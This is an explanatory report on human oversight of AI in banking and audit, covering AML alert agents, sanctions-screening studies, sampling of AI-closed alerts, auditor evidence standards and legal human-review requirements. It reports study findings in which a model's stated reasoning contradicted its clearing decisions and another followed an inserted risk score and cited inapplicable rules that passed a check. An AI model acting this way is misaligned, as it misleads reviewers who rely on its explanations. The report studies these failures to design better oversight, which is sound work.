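FIS, a US company that sells banking software, has released an agent that collects the evidence on an alert and recommends an outcome. It uses Anthropic's Claude models and links each statement to its source record. Amalgamated Bank is deploying it. No case can close until an analyst confirms it, The Paypers reports.

The bank expects the agent to cut Level 1 review time by more than 90%. According to research cited by FIS, analysts spend 40% to 60% of investigation time assembling data. If the same is true at Level 1, an agent that assembled all the data would save at most 60% of review time. A 90% cut would also require analysts to spend at least 75% less time on everything else, including judging the evidence. Some of that saving could come from faster writing, but the bank should test whether analysts still catch wrong recommendations at that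 speed.

The British bank Starling has an AI agent that investigates a money-laundering alert, documents its work and issues a decision within 17 seconds, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026). Starling hasn't disclosed whether analysts approve each decision, check a sample or do neither. It also hasn't disclosed how many alerts the agent handles or how often it is wrong.

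Other banks describe a more limited role for AI. The consultancy McKinsey has seen banks cut human processing time in these investigations by more than 40%, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks' transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. Hans-Georg Beyer, Commerzbank's chief credit risk officer, told McKinsey that "all judgments remain with our team". McKinsey also warns that 30% to 50% of the agents in a network may have to work on quality checks and traceability. Few banks in Hong Kong use autonomous agents in their core detection systems, according to Rowena's (2026) *4 Ways Hong Kong Banks Fight Financial Crime Using AI*. One regional bank there uses machine learning to rank alerts, which determines what analysts see first.

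A bank can also put an AI agent's limits in writing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives an example for an agent that triages retail customers' alerts. The agent may read case data, draft a narrative and recommend an outcome, but it may not close a case, file a report, freeze an account or contact a customer. An analyst approves every outcome. *Agentic AI* (2025), by the law firm Phelps Dunbar, likewise advises US community banks to require human sign-off on suspicious activity reports. Sign-off protects the quality of the reports, but it doesn't cover alerts that an AI system closes before anyone considers filing one.

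### How accurate are language models compared with analysts?

Few studies compare AI with human analysts on real cases. The most useful one covers name screening, in which a company checks whether a customer is on a watchlist. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (2025) tested an agent on 11,846 cases from TikTok Pay, of which only 156 were true matches. When the agent was unsure, it could ask a compliance expert, up to a set limit.

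| Questions allowed | True matches caught | Harmless cases cleared | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 72% | 0.13 minutes |
| 1,000 | 89% | 80% | 0.23 minutes |
| 3,121 (as many as it wanted) | 94% | 88% | 0.41 minutes |
| Experts working alone | 100% | 100% | 12 minutes |

Even with unlimited questions, the agent missed about nine of the 156 matches. It probably did not flag them as uncertain and ask, or it misjudged the answer, so reviewing only its uncertain cases would not have been enough to catch them all. The experts probably scored perfectly because their own decisions served as the correct answers, not because they never make mistakes. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and current models may do considerably better.

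In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026), who works for a Turkish bank, tested newer models that a bank can run on its own computers. Huyut created 12,200 artificial customers, some based on people on the UK and EU sanctions lists. Three models then decided whether to clear the resulting alerts. The bank's policy allowed them to clear an alert only if the customer's date of birth clearly conflicted with the list or the name was clearly different.

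The models sent between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 to the second level, compared with 24.4 for a fixed rule that checked only dates. They wrongly cleared 1.6% to 2.2% of the listed people who had triggered an alert, while the rule cleared none. These figures leave out 21 customers whom Huyut had accidentally given conflicting dates of birth. The models passed a safety test only when those customers were included.

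Each model had its own weakness. One treated small differences in dates as conflicts, although the policy prohibited this. According to Huyut, *OpenSanctions Pairs*, a benchmark built from public sanctions data, had found the same fault in other models. Another model treated typing errors and changes in word order as different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, the third described the evidence correctly but still cleared the customer, so a reviewer who read only its reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

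Huyut concludes that a fixed rule should check the dates and a model should judge only the names. A simple program could also compare each model's stated findings with its decision, which would have caught the third model's contradictions with very little extra work.

In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Federal Reserve economists Allen and Hatfield (2025) got more favourable results. Language models reduced false positives by 92% and increased detection by 11% compared with the best conventional name-matching method. But the test used organisations' names and addresses with artificial variations, and it didn't include human analysts. Allen and Hatfield also suggest using conventional matching for clear cases and a language model for uncertain ones. This took 45% less time than using the model for everything, with no loss of accuracy. At a bank that adopts this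 design, uncertain cases that might previously have gone to a person would go to the language model first.

### Sampling closed alerts

Analysts already see the alerts that an AI system escalates, so the sample for quality checks should come from the alerts it closes. Huyut also recommends this, and adds that sending fewer alerts to people reduces human involvement in the decisions the system makes itself. This reduction matters under the EU's new money-laundering regulation, which a later section covers.

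Suppose an AI system closes 30,000 alerts a month, 60 of them wrongly, and a quality team reinvestigates 300 of the closed alerts, chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the 60 is about 0.998^300, or 55%. The team is therefore more likely than not to find no errors, even though the bank failed to follow up 60 suspicious cases that month.

If reviewers find no wrong closures in a sample of 300, the sample-size formula from the earlier section gives an upper limit of about 1%, or 300 wrong closures. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 60 wrong closures, the team would have to check about 1,460 alerts. At 12 minutes each, that would take about 290 hours, instead of 60 hours for a sample of 300. If reviewers recognise only half of the wrong closures they see, there is a 74% chance that they will find none in a sample of 300.

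The bank is more likely to find a wrong closure with 300 checks if it concentrates them where errors are likely. Suppose the system gives each alert a suspicion score, and 40 of the 60 wrong closures are among the 1,500 closed alerts with the highest scores. If the team checks 150 of those and 150 of the other 28,500, it has about a 99% chance of finding at least one wrong closure.

However, the system rated the other 20 wrongly closed alerts harmless with high confidence, and the second part of the sample has only about a 10% chance of finding any of them. The team should still keep that part, since the system may also rate a new kind of crime as harmless. Over a year, the chance rises to about 70% if the same number of these errors occurs each month.

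If the sample contains a wrongly closed alert, the bank has to reopen it, decide whether to file a late report, and look for other alerts wrongly closed for the same reason.

### Testing just above and just below a threshold

A sample of closed alerts can't reveal suspicious customers who never triggered an alert. To find them, banks investigate cases on both sides of a threshold. Suppose a rule flags customers who deposit more than $20,000 in cash in a week. Analysts take 200 customers who deposited between $16,000 and $20,000 and investigate them as if the rule had flagged them. If six turn out to be suspicious, the threshold is probably too high.

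Analysts also look at 200 alerts for deposits between $20,000 and $24,000. If none of them led to a report, the bank may be able to raise the threshold and save some work. Banks call this above-the-line testing. It mostly saves money, while the first test, called below-the-line testing, matters more for catching crime.

The same method works for an AI system that closes alerts with a suspicion score below 20 out of 100. Suppose analysts recheck 400 closed alerts with scores between 15 and 20 and find that eight, or 2%, should have stayed open. That error rate is ten times the overall rate in the previous example. The bank should lower the threshold to 15, send alerts in that range to analysts, and then recheck closed alerts with scores just below 15.

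Huyut's experiment illustrates how screening software can miss listed people whose names score below the alert threshold. The software raised an alert when a customer's name scored at least 85 out of 100 for similarity to a listed name. It found every listed person whose name was spelled exactly as on the list, but only 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names. Overall, it missed 83 of 1,200 listed people. The worst of the three models then wrongly cleared another 25. A bank that sampled only closed alerts could not have found the 83, because the software never raised alerts for them.

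Starling had problems of this kind before it introduced its agent. In 2024 the UK's FCA fined the bank about €34 million for failings between 2019 and 2023. The Paypers reports that Starling had no formal method for testing and calibrating its sanctions screening, and that until early 2023 it checked customers against only part of the UK sanctions list. Threshold tests alone might not have exposed the incomplete list, because the software can't score a name it doesn't have. A more direct test is to run every name on the official list through the system and confirm that each raises an alert.

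### Blind double review

In a blind double review, two analysts separately investigate the same closed alerts without seeing the AI's decision, its reasons or each other's answers. A third person resolves any disagreement.

An analyst who starts from the AI's explanation may be checking reasons that had little to do with the decision, so it makes sense to hide the explanation. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) examined a system for monitoring cryptocurrency transactions in which a language model makes the final judgement. When the model had only anonymous data about a transaction, it followed whatever risk score the researchers inserted. It also cited regulatory clauses that didn't apply, and an automatic citation check accepted them.

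Analysts who worked with the money-mule system said its narrative explanations made triage easier and drew their attention to warning signs they didn't usually monitor. A sensible compromise is to let analysts use the narratives in daily work but leave them out of the quality sample.

Torres and colleagues test the AI's explanations by changing a key fact in an alert, such as a link to a high-risk account, and checking whether the recommendation and the reasons change accordingly. On artificial data, their system scored 0.98 for valid citations but only 0.76 on this test. A bank that checks only whether citations are valid could therefore overestimate how well the explanations reflect the decisions.

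Double review can also help estimate how many errors both analysts missed. Suppose the first analyst finds ten wrong closures in a batch and the second finds nine, six of which are the same. The second analyst found six of the first's ten, which suggests that the second catches about 60% of all errors. If so, the nine they found imply about 15 in total. The two analysts found 13 between them, so about two probably remain. With such small numbers this is only a rough estimate, and it will be too low if both analysts tend to miss the same difficult cases.

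The method costs twice as much as a single review, so it makes most sense for high-risk customers and for checking the quality team itself. Frequent disagreement can also mean that the bank's policy is unclear, in which case a better AI system won't solve the problem.

### Look-back reviews after a failure

When a bank discovers that its monitoring has failed, it may have to re-examine old alerts and transactions, often at a regulator's request. It first determines when the fault began and which alerts were affected. Analysts then investigate those alerts again and file any reports that the bank should have filed at the time.

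Good records can greatly reduce the time needed to recheck alerts closed by a faulty model. If the model closed 30,000 alerts a month for five months, reviewing all 150,000 at 12 minutes each would take 30,000 hours. If logs of the model version and the reason for each closure let the bank trace the fault to 4,000 alerts, reviewing those would take 800 hours. The bank would also need to review a random sample of the remaining alerts to confirm that the fault didn't affect them.

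A Dutch case shows what can happen when such records are missing. In May 2025 the Dutch central bank, DNB, fined the online bank bunq €2.6 million for failing to follow up alerts properly between January 2021 and May 2022. According to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025), bunq had investigated some signs of possible crime too superficially or not at all. It also couldn't explain why it had reported some transactions to the authorities but not similar ones.

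DNB first requested the files of 26 customers, with all their alerts and transactions. According to the full decision, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), DNB found that in the first five files it discussed with bunq, the bank hadn't properly recorded why an alert had been raised or what justified closing it. bunq acknowledged it might have accidentally missed some risk indicators. Its repair programme, which included an analysis of its customers, ran until the end of 2024. The bank appealed the fine in November 2025.

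DNB doesn't blame AI for these failures in its summary of the decision. bunq did win a court case in 2022 over the use of machine learning in its money-laundering controls, as Payment Expert reports in *DNB fines bunq $3 million for AML monitoring failures* (2025). In Hong Kong, the HKMA's head of enforcement, Raymond Chan, has said that the regulator will never accept a bank's excuse that a machine caused a control failure, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026).

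The fine was based on only four customer files, all for high-risk customers. A bank with a very low overall error rate can therefore still face a penalty if the few alerts it wrongly closes involve customers it already knew were risky. Having an analyst decide every alert about those customers is safer.

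## What evidence of human review do external auditors require?

When DNB asked for bunq's files, the bank couldn't show why it had closed its alerts. A controller who approves AI-drafted accruals can end up in the same position. The external auditor often arrives months after a close and has to judge the review from the controller's notes, the systems' records and whatever the controller can still explain.

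### Four kinds of test

Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, the auditor tests both the design and the operation of a control. The design is effective if the control would prevent or detect material errors when competent people with the necessary authority carry it out as prescribed. The operation is effective if such people did carry it out that way.

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most. For a controller's monthly review of accruals, they could look like this:

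- Inquiry: the auditor asks the controller how the review works and what would lead to a rejection.
- Observation: the auditor watches the controller review one month's accruals.
- Inspection: the auditor reads the reports, notes and emails from an earlier month's review.
- Re-performance: the auditor takes the information the controller had, repeats the comparison, and sees whether the same accruals need explaining and whether the explanations hold up.

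Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. Observation has a weakness too, because a controller may take more care when an auditor is watching. Auditors therefore combine the tests, often in a walkthrough that follows one transaction from its origin to the accounts. For an accrual, the auditor starts with the supplier's contract and follows the AI's draft through the controller's approval to the ledger. Along the way, the auditor asks staff what they think the procedure requires, which can reveal that a necessary check is missing.

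The auditor needs more evidence when the control carries more risk. Concluding that a control fails takes less evidence than concluding that it works. A control can be effective despite some deviations, but UK firms typically test only two to four occurrences of a monthly control, so one month without a record of the review can cast doubt on the whole year.

The external auditor may also use tests by the company's internal auditors if those auditors are competent and objective enough, but has to do more of the work for riskier controls. The PCAOB defines competence and objectivity as qualities of people, so if the internal auditors used an AI tool to test the controller's review, the external auditor would presumably have to assess the people who chose the tool and checked its results.

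### Why a signature is weak evidence

A signature shows that someone with the controller's login approved the accruals on a certain date, but not what the controller looked at. It looks the same whether the controller compared every accrual with a contract or clicked "approve" without checking any of them.

Even a careful review can be too coarse to catch a material error, which auditors call a lack of precision. Suppose the AI drafts 140 accruals totalling $8 million for the manufacturer's year-end, and an error of $1.5 million would be material. The controller compares the month's expenses in each of ten categories with the budget and investigates any difference of more than $200,000.

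Each category could then be wrong by $200,000 without prompting a question. If all ten were wrong in the same direction, the total error would be $2 million, which is material. This would be very unlikely if ten clerks had prepared the accruals independently, but a model that overlooks suppliers with quarterly bills could understate all ten categories at once. With a tolerance of $100,000, the total error that could go unquestioned would be at most $1 million.

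Small errors can also build up over several months. Suppose a freight company that charges $150,000 a month switches to quarterly bills in October, and the AI stops accruing its charges. Freight expenses are $150,000 below budget each month from October to December, within the $200,000 tolerance. By December 31 the manufacturer owes the freight company $450,000 that isn't in its accounts. A $100,000 tolerance would catch the gap in October, unless other carriers cost $80,000 more than budgeted and reduced the difference to $70,000.

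This control has a design weakness, so it can fail even if the controller follows the procedure perfectly every month. The PCAOB applies the same standard when a company argues that one control makes up for a weakness in another. The manufacturer's budget comparison could make up for a faulty accrual process only if the comparison is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. If it is that precise, the auditor may not need to test any other control over the same risk.

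The auditor should focus especially on missing accruals. As the PCAOB notes, the recorded amount generally limits how far an account can be overstated, but an understatement could be larger. The manufacturer's accruals can be overstated by at most about $8 million, but those missing from the list of 140 could total more than that.

### What the controller should write down

A better review would compare the accruals supplier by supplier with the list of active contracts. The table shows how the controller's notes on that review could help or fail to help the auditor.

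| What the auditor wants to know | A note that shows little | A note the auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| What did the controller compare? | "Reviewed accruals" | The 140 accruals against active contracts and the last three months' invoices |
| At what tolerance? | "No unusual variances" | Any supplier more than $50,000 from the expected amount, and any contract with no invoice or accrual |
| What did the controller question? | Nothing | No October accrual for the freight company, which normally charges $150,000 |
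| How did the controller resolve it? | "OK per accounts payable" | The new contract shows quarterly billing; entry of $150,000 posted; 11 other suppliers checked for the same change |

The auditor can use the notes in the last column to repeat the comparison, open the contract and find the correcting entry in the ledger. The PCAOB doesn't prescribe this form, and it accepts that smaller companies may keep less formal records. The auditor can then combine questions with other tests, such as watching the review or re-performing it.

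Some months will have no differences above the tolerance, so the controller will have nothing to question. The record should still include the comparison, because otherwise the auditor can't tell a clean month from a skipped review. If every month the auditor selects is clean, the auditor has little evidence of what the controller does when something is wrong. Adding a month with exceptions to the sample would be sensible.

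If a controller questions none of the AI's outputs all year, the auditor should ask why. The AI may be very accurate, the tolerance may be too wide, or the controller may not be checking the outputs. Re-performance can usually distinguish between these explanations, and the planted errors described earlier would give the company its own evidence.

In COSO's example, the accounting team responded to a missing accrual by also having the controller review the logic behind the automatic accruals at each close. This separate review needs its own evidence. The file should show which instructions and settings the controller read, what had changed since the previous close, and which suppliers the controller used to test the change. Someone who can't interpret the settings isn't competent to do this review, regardless of their accounting experience.

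### Could the controller trust the report?

The controller's comparison is only as reliable as the information it uses. Suppose the list of active suppliers comes from the AI system's own table of regular billers, and the system removed the freight company from the table when the monthly invoices stopped. The comparison would then have no row for the freight company. The controller could check every remaining line carefully and still miss the omission, and an auditor who re-performed the review with the same report could get the same wrong result.

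AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, therefore requires auditors who use information produced by the company to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the controls over them. They must also evaluate whether it is precise and detailed enough for their purpose. At the manufacturer, the auditor could:

- Compare the total of the accrual list with the ledger, to see whether the list is complete.
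- Pick contracts from the purchasing department's files and look for them in the supplier list.
- Trace some of the expected amounts back to signed contracts.
- Find out who can change the report's filters, and whether anyone did.

The controller should do similar checks before relying on the report, at least when someone has changed it. COSO recommends recording where each piece of data came from, which file and version it was in, and how the system captured it. It also recommends reconciling the data before and after the system transforms it. With those records, the controller might notice that the supplier list had shrunk from 312 names to 311.

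AI can also write the explanations that the controller is supposed to check. For example, a tool might comment that freight costs fell because the manufacturer shipped fewer goods. This is plausible, and the controller can check it against the warehouse's shipping records in two minutes. If the controller copies the comment into the file without checking it, the auditor will find a relevant, well-written explanation but no evidence that a person reviewed it.

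### Records of what the AI did

Suppose the controller instead approves the accruals using only the AI's output. Management is then relying on the AI, so it needs the fuller set of records that COSO expects. For the accruals, an auditor would look for:

- The prompt, so that the auditor can check whether December's instructions were the ones the company had approved.
- The configuration, such as the confidence threshold and the sources from which the model retrieved data.
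- The model version, which shows whether tests from September still apply in December.
- The reason for the sample, if people checked only some of the accruals.
- The resolution of each exception, with the documents that support it.
- Enough retained evidence to show that the control was well designed and worked.

For areas of significant impact, COSO adds an AI "bill of materials", which includes logs of the prompts, outputs, system messages, parameters and plugins. When people override the system, their reasons should stay attached to the transaction. When reviewers disagree about an estimate or forecast, the company should also keep the contrary information. This helps auditors because they can't tell whether anyone challenged the final figure if the file contains only support for it.

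Software can save most of these records automatically, but the controller's reasoning takes more effort to record. The logs cover only what the AI did, so they can't replace that reasoning, though a company may be tempted to use them that way. Even if it stored every prompt and output for seven years, it could still have no evidence that a person compared any accrual with a contract.

COSO also suggests that companies may have to redefine a control failure, judging an AI system against several tolerances, such as accuracy, bias and data leakage, instead of a single pass or fail. Such measures can help a company manage a system, but the auditor still has to convert them into a dollar amount of error. A system that gets 98% of accruals right would get about three of the 140 wrong. Errors in three small accruals would be trivial, but if the AI had invented three accruals of $600,000 each, the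 error would be $1.8 million, which is material.

### A new model in November

The auditor's opinion on ICFR applies to the last day of the company's fiscal year. Auditors often test controls earlier and then find out what has changed since. The PCAOB says how much extra work is needed depends on the control's risk, the earlier results, the length of the remaining period and the possibility of significant changes. If the risk that the control has stopped working is low, asking staff may be enough.

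If the manufacturer's vendor replaced the model on November 15, the controller's review might not change, but it would have to catch different errors. The new model would draft accruals for only two month-ends, November and December, before the opinion date, and the team would close December's books in January. The auditor would probably want to test both reviews, and a problem in either would leave no time to fix the control and show that it works.

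A company that can choose the date should therefore change the model early in the year. If it can't, it should tell the auditor before the change, keep the comparison of the old and new versions, and go back to the full checking described earlier. Auditors have to vary their tests from year to year to keep them unpredictable, so keeping good records only for the months they usually select is risky.

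### Confidence without documentation

Finance leaders are more confident about explaining AI output than their records justify. In a 2026 survey of 200 finance leaders reported in BDO's *Beyond adoption*, 99% said their organisation used AI to produce or inform at least one estimate or judgement that the external auditor reviews. While 95% said they were very or somewhat prepared to explain AI-generated information to the auditor and provide evidence for it, only 49% said they had the documentation and processes to do so for all AI-assisted outputs.

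If the percentages are exact, at least 92 of the 200 felt prepared without having full documentation. Both answers could be honest, since a company with good records for its major estimates and none for a minor forecast could be "somewhat prepared" without having documented "all" outputs. Finance leaders were judging their own preparation, so the survey doesn't show how many companies would satisfy an auditor. BDO also sells audits, so it has an interest in the subject. Still, a gap of 46 percentage points is large, and a company can test itself by asking someone outside the finance team to reconstruct one AI-assisted estimate from the file.

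The problem is likely to affect more companies as they adopt AI. In a survey by KPMG (2026), active use of AI across the finance function rose from 30% in 2024 to 75%. KPMG also found that 33% of the organisations it classes as "assurance-ready" reported error reduction, compared with 6% of the others. Better records did not necessarily cause the improvement, since well-run finance departments may be better at both keeping records and reducing errors.

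### Where the PCAOB stands

The PCAOB has no AI-specific requirement for human review of either a company's AI output or an auditor's. AS 2201 covers information technology in general terms. Amendments effective December 15, 2026 change one paragraph about planning and add a new one, so the rules on testing controls stay the same. A controller's review of accruals must meet the same standard of precision whether a junior accountant or an AI model drafted them.

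Calls for more specific guidance have been growing for years. In May 2024 the PCAOB's technology working group recommended that the board issue guidance and test new technologies such as AI in the field. The PCAOB did not release the group's report until September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Task Force Calls on Audit Regulator to Champion AI Adoption* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that two months later Christina Ho, then a board member, said the PCAOB had fallen behind and firms needed principle-based guidance on validating models, documentation and quality control.

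On March 31, 2026, the PCAOB, under new leadership, asked for comments on its priorities for the next five years. Its question about AI was how the board itself might use the technology to protect investors, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB seeks input on its strategic priorities* (2026). Many respondents instead asked for clear guidance on the practical use of AI, which was among the main themes of the 71 comment letters, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030*. The draft plan that followed includes an objective to develop the PCAOB's internal AI capabilities.

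The PCAOB (2026) opened a second consultation on June 23, this time asking which standards it should work on. One possible project, on data and technology, would consider changes related to AI and digital assets. The project had been on the board's agenda before, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB seeks public input on standard setting priorities for the first time*. One letter excerpted in Going Concern's *Firms (and Some Guy Obsessed With China) Have Weighed in* recommends issuing guidance on the existing standards in the short term and forming an AI task force to inform any later changes.

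That order makes sense because the existing standard already covers the controller's review quite well, and a detailed rule about today's models could be out of date before it took effect. But without guidance, each audit firm has to decide how much evidence of prompts and model versions is enough, so two companies with the same control could get different answers. The PCAOB updated its standard-setting and research agendas around the start of October (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026). An agenda item wouldn't bind auditors until the board adopted a standard and the SEC approved it.

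In the UK, the FRC also reviews companies' published reports. In its latest annual review, it says it expects companies to maintain effective oversight and control where they use AI in the reporting process during the next reporting season, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Insights From The FRC Annual Review Of Corporate Reporting* (2026).

### Who reviews the auditor's AI?

Auditors now use AI for their own work, so they also have to decide how to review its output. In the United States, AS 2201 requires the auditor to supervise the engagement team properly and to exercise professional scepticism, and it does not exempt work that a team member did with AI. The partner who signs the opinion needs evidence that someone competent checked the tool's work.

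The FRC has gone further than the PCAOB in explaining what this means. In June 2025 it published its first guidance on AI in audits, *AI in audit* (FRC, 2025), which works through a hypothetical tool and explains what auditors should document. Under the guidance, each audit file needs some documentation of the AI tool, but the firm can keep part of the information about the tool's development and operation centrally rather than repeat it in every file.

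Alongside the guidance, the FRC reviewed how the six largest UK firms certify new technology. It found that they had no formal way to measure how AI and other automated tools affected audit quality (Accountancy Age, *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality*, 2025). Such a firm can confirm that a tool works as intended without knowing whether auditors who use it find more misstatements.

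The FRC followed in March 2026 with guidance on generative and agentic AI, which it calls the first from any audit regulator (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). The guidance leaves the amount of review to professional judgement. A firm may reasonably review less when a tool has consistently done well in testing and staff know how to use it, and more when auditors write their own prompts, because central testing can't cover every prompt.

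The FRC says reviewers need to be competent enough to recognise errors in the AI's output, which for some uses means specialist expertise. They should consider whether the output is complete, accurate, internally consistent and consistent with what they know about the company. They may also need to form their own view first. For example, an auditor who receives an AI-generated list of risks might write a separate list and compare the two.

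In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor prompts an AI tool to compare each of a company's controls with set criteria and then combine the results into an overall evaluation. The auditor doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so the evaluation may be too favourable. At the manufacturer, the supplier comparison and the budget comparison might each look well designed, although both depend on the same incomplete supplier list. A reviewer who checked the tool's answers one by one would find nothing wrong.

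The FRC also warns against overestimating results that cover a whole population. An AI tool may assess all 140 accruals instead of a sample of 25, but its conclusion about each one may be weaker than an auditor's would be after reading the contract. An imperfect tool can still be the better choice if it reduces the overall risk of a wrong opinion more than the alternatives do. A firm needs some idea of how often the tool is wrong to make that argument, which makes the lack of formal measurement in 2025 more serious.

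With AI agents, a person may also have to review intermediate steps, at what the FRC calls control points. They might have to approve an agent's plan before it starts, or check its results before it draws conclusions from them. A firm should choose control points where errors are likely or would do the most damage. If an agent misunderstands its goal in the first step, a review of its final memo may come too late to save the work.

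### When the auditor's findings become the company's control

Auditors whose tools analyse every transaction will notice things that their clients would like to know. In November 2026, the FRC published guidance on how sharing these findings can affect auditors' independence. *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the guidance also covers giving clients access to the technology, and that it explains existing requirements without adding new ones. The guidance doesn't deal with how people should review AI output.

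Suppose the auditor finds, using its tool, that the manufacturer's model doesn't accrue for suppliers that bill quarterly. If this is a significant deficiency in internal control, auditing standards require the auditor to report it, and the FRC says such required reporting doesn't threaten independence. Sending the manufacturer a list of missing accruals every month would be different. The controller might come to depend on the list, and the auditor would in effect be helping to run a control that it also has to audit.

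The FRC also sees a risk when the finding comes from technology the client lacks, because the auditor may seem to be demonstrating a product to win more work. The manufacturer's safest response to a useful finding is to build its own check, with its own staff and records.

### KPMG's trial with more than 100 agents

In 2026 KPMG ran its first AI-based audit of a UK-listed company, an unnamed FTSE 250 member, alongside its conventional audit. A team built more than 100 agents in four months, according to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026). The agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work, suggested next steps and drafted conclusions. KPMG didn't rely on any of the agents' work when it signed its opinion on the company's accounts.

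People were involved throughout. They set the agents' objectives, supplied information about the business and earlier audits, checked the work periodically and challenged the conclusions. In one area, a person had to intervene because an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. An audit partner then signed off the experimental audit. Two partners and a director worked on the project with other staff, but KPMG hasn't disclosed the size of the team, so outsiders cannot tell how much human review the agents needed.

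Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said the agents had sometimes asked better questions than the accountants and in several cases had gone much deeper. That is plausible, since an agent can read every contract, while a junior auditor has time for only a few. But this is KPMG's judgement of its own project, and the published account gives no figures for the errors the agents or the accountants missed. The one reported intervention shows that people caught at least one failure, but not how many they missed.

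Running the two audits in parallel was a sensible precaution, and the FRC notes that firms often do this before fully certifying a tool. PwC has also run several parallel audits. But a parallel audit reveals little about errors that both teams miss. KPMG could measure those by planting known misstatements in a copy of a client's records.

Burnet said the system recorded the agents' interactions with documents down to individual characters, with timestamps. Such a log would let a reviewer see which sentence of a contract an agent had used, which is better than most human working papers. The partner's review still needs its own record, as the controller's does. A useful file would show which of the agents' conclusions the staff challenged, what they compared them with and which they changed.

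An October report by the Centre for Public Interest Audit, a research group for large audit firms, found that 23% of audit committee chairs had limited confidence in AI. Their concerns included auditors relying on it too much. KPMG plans to extend the trial to up to 20 larger audits. Burnet said the technology isn't yet available at the scale needed for thousands of audits, and that few companies have data clean enough for the agents to use.

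## In which financial decisions does the law require a human?

An auditor tests whether a company carried out the reviews it designed for itself, but the law also requires a person to be involved in some decisions. Most of these are about individuals, such as whether a bank lends to someone or keeps them as a customer, and none is about matching invoices.

The laws differ in what they require of that person. A loan officer may have to take part before a decision takes effect, or only be available if the applicant objects. An executive may only have to answer for the result. The table shows the law as of December 2026. Its answers about sampling are based on the wording of each law, because courts have rarely dealt with the question.

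| Law | Decision | What a person must do | Could reviewing a sample satisfy it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as refusing a loan | Intervene if the applicant asks | No | In force |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Consumer loans assessed with automated processing | Explain and review if the applicant asks | No | Applies since November 20, 2026, through national laws |
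| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Credit scoring, and pricing of life and health insurance | Oversee the system and be able to override it | Possibly | Applies from December 2, 2027 |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation, Article 76 | Accepting, refusing or keeping a customer | Intervene meaningfully in the decision | Probably not | Applies from July 10, 2027 |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 302 | Certifying a company's financial reports | Sign and be accountable | Yes, for the controls behind the report | In force |
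| US credit laws | Refusing credit | Nothing specific, but the lender must give reasons | No human review required | In force |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Some lending decisions | Decide, or hear an appeal, unless the applicant can opt out | No | Existing users must comply by January 1, 2027 |
| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | Intervene if the applicant asks | No | In force since February 5, 2026 |
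| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Loan screening | Manage and supervise the system | Possibly | In force since January 22, 2026 |

### Fully automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice treated the article as a prohibition in principle, so it protects applicants even if they don't invoke it.

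A bank may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. In each case the applicant must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the decision.

A bank can therefore comply either by involving a person meaningfully in every refusal, which takes the refusals outside Article 22, or by automating them under an exception and having staff ready for the applicants who object. Reviewing a random 5% of refusals does neither, because the other 95% are still fully automated. The bank can use the sample to estimate how often its model is wrong, but the review gives no rights to applicants outside the sample.

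The European Commission has proposed rewriting the article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states' governments seem less keen on the change, since an early compromise text from their negotiations in the Council appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on October 21. The Society for Computers & Law's summary of that position, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists several amendments to the GDPR but none to Article 22. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament can begin only after Parliament agrees its own position.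 The current Article 22 applies until those talks finish.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal. The CJEU's 2023 judgment limits this option when the refusal depends on a credit score from another company.

A German woman, whom the court calls OQ, could not get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

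The CJEU disagreed. It held that producing a score is already an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. SCHUFA therefore needs its own exception, even if a bank employee later signs the refusal.

The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

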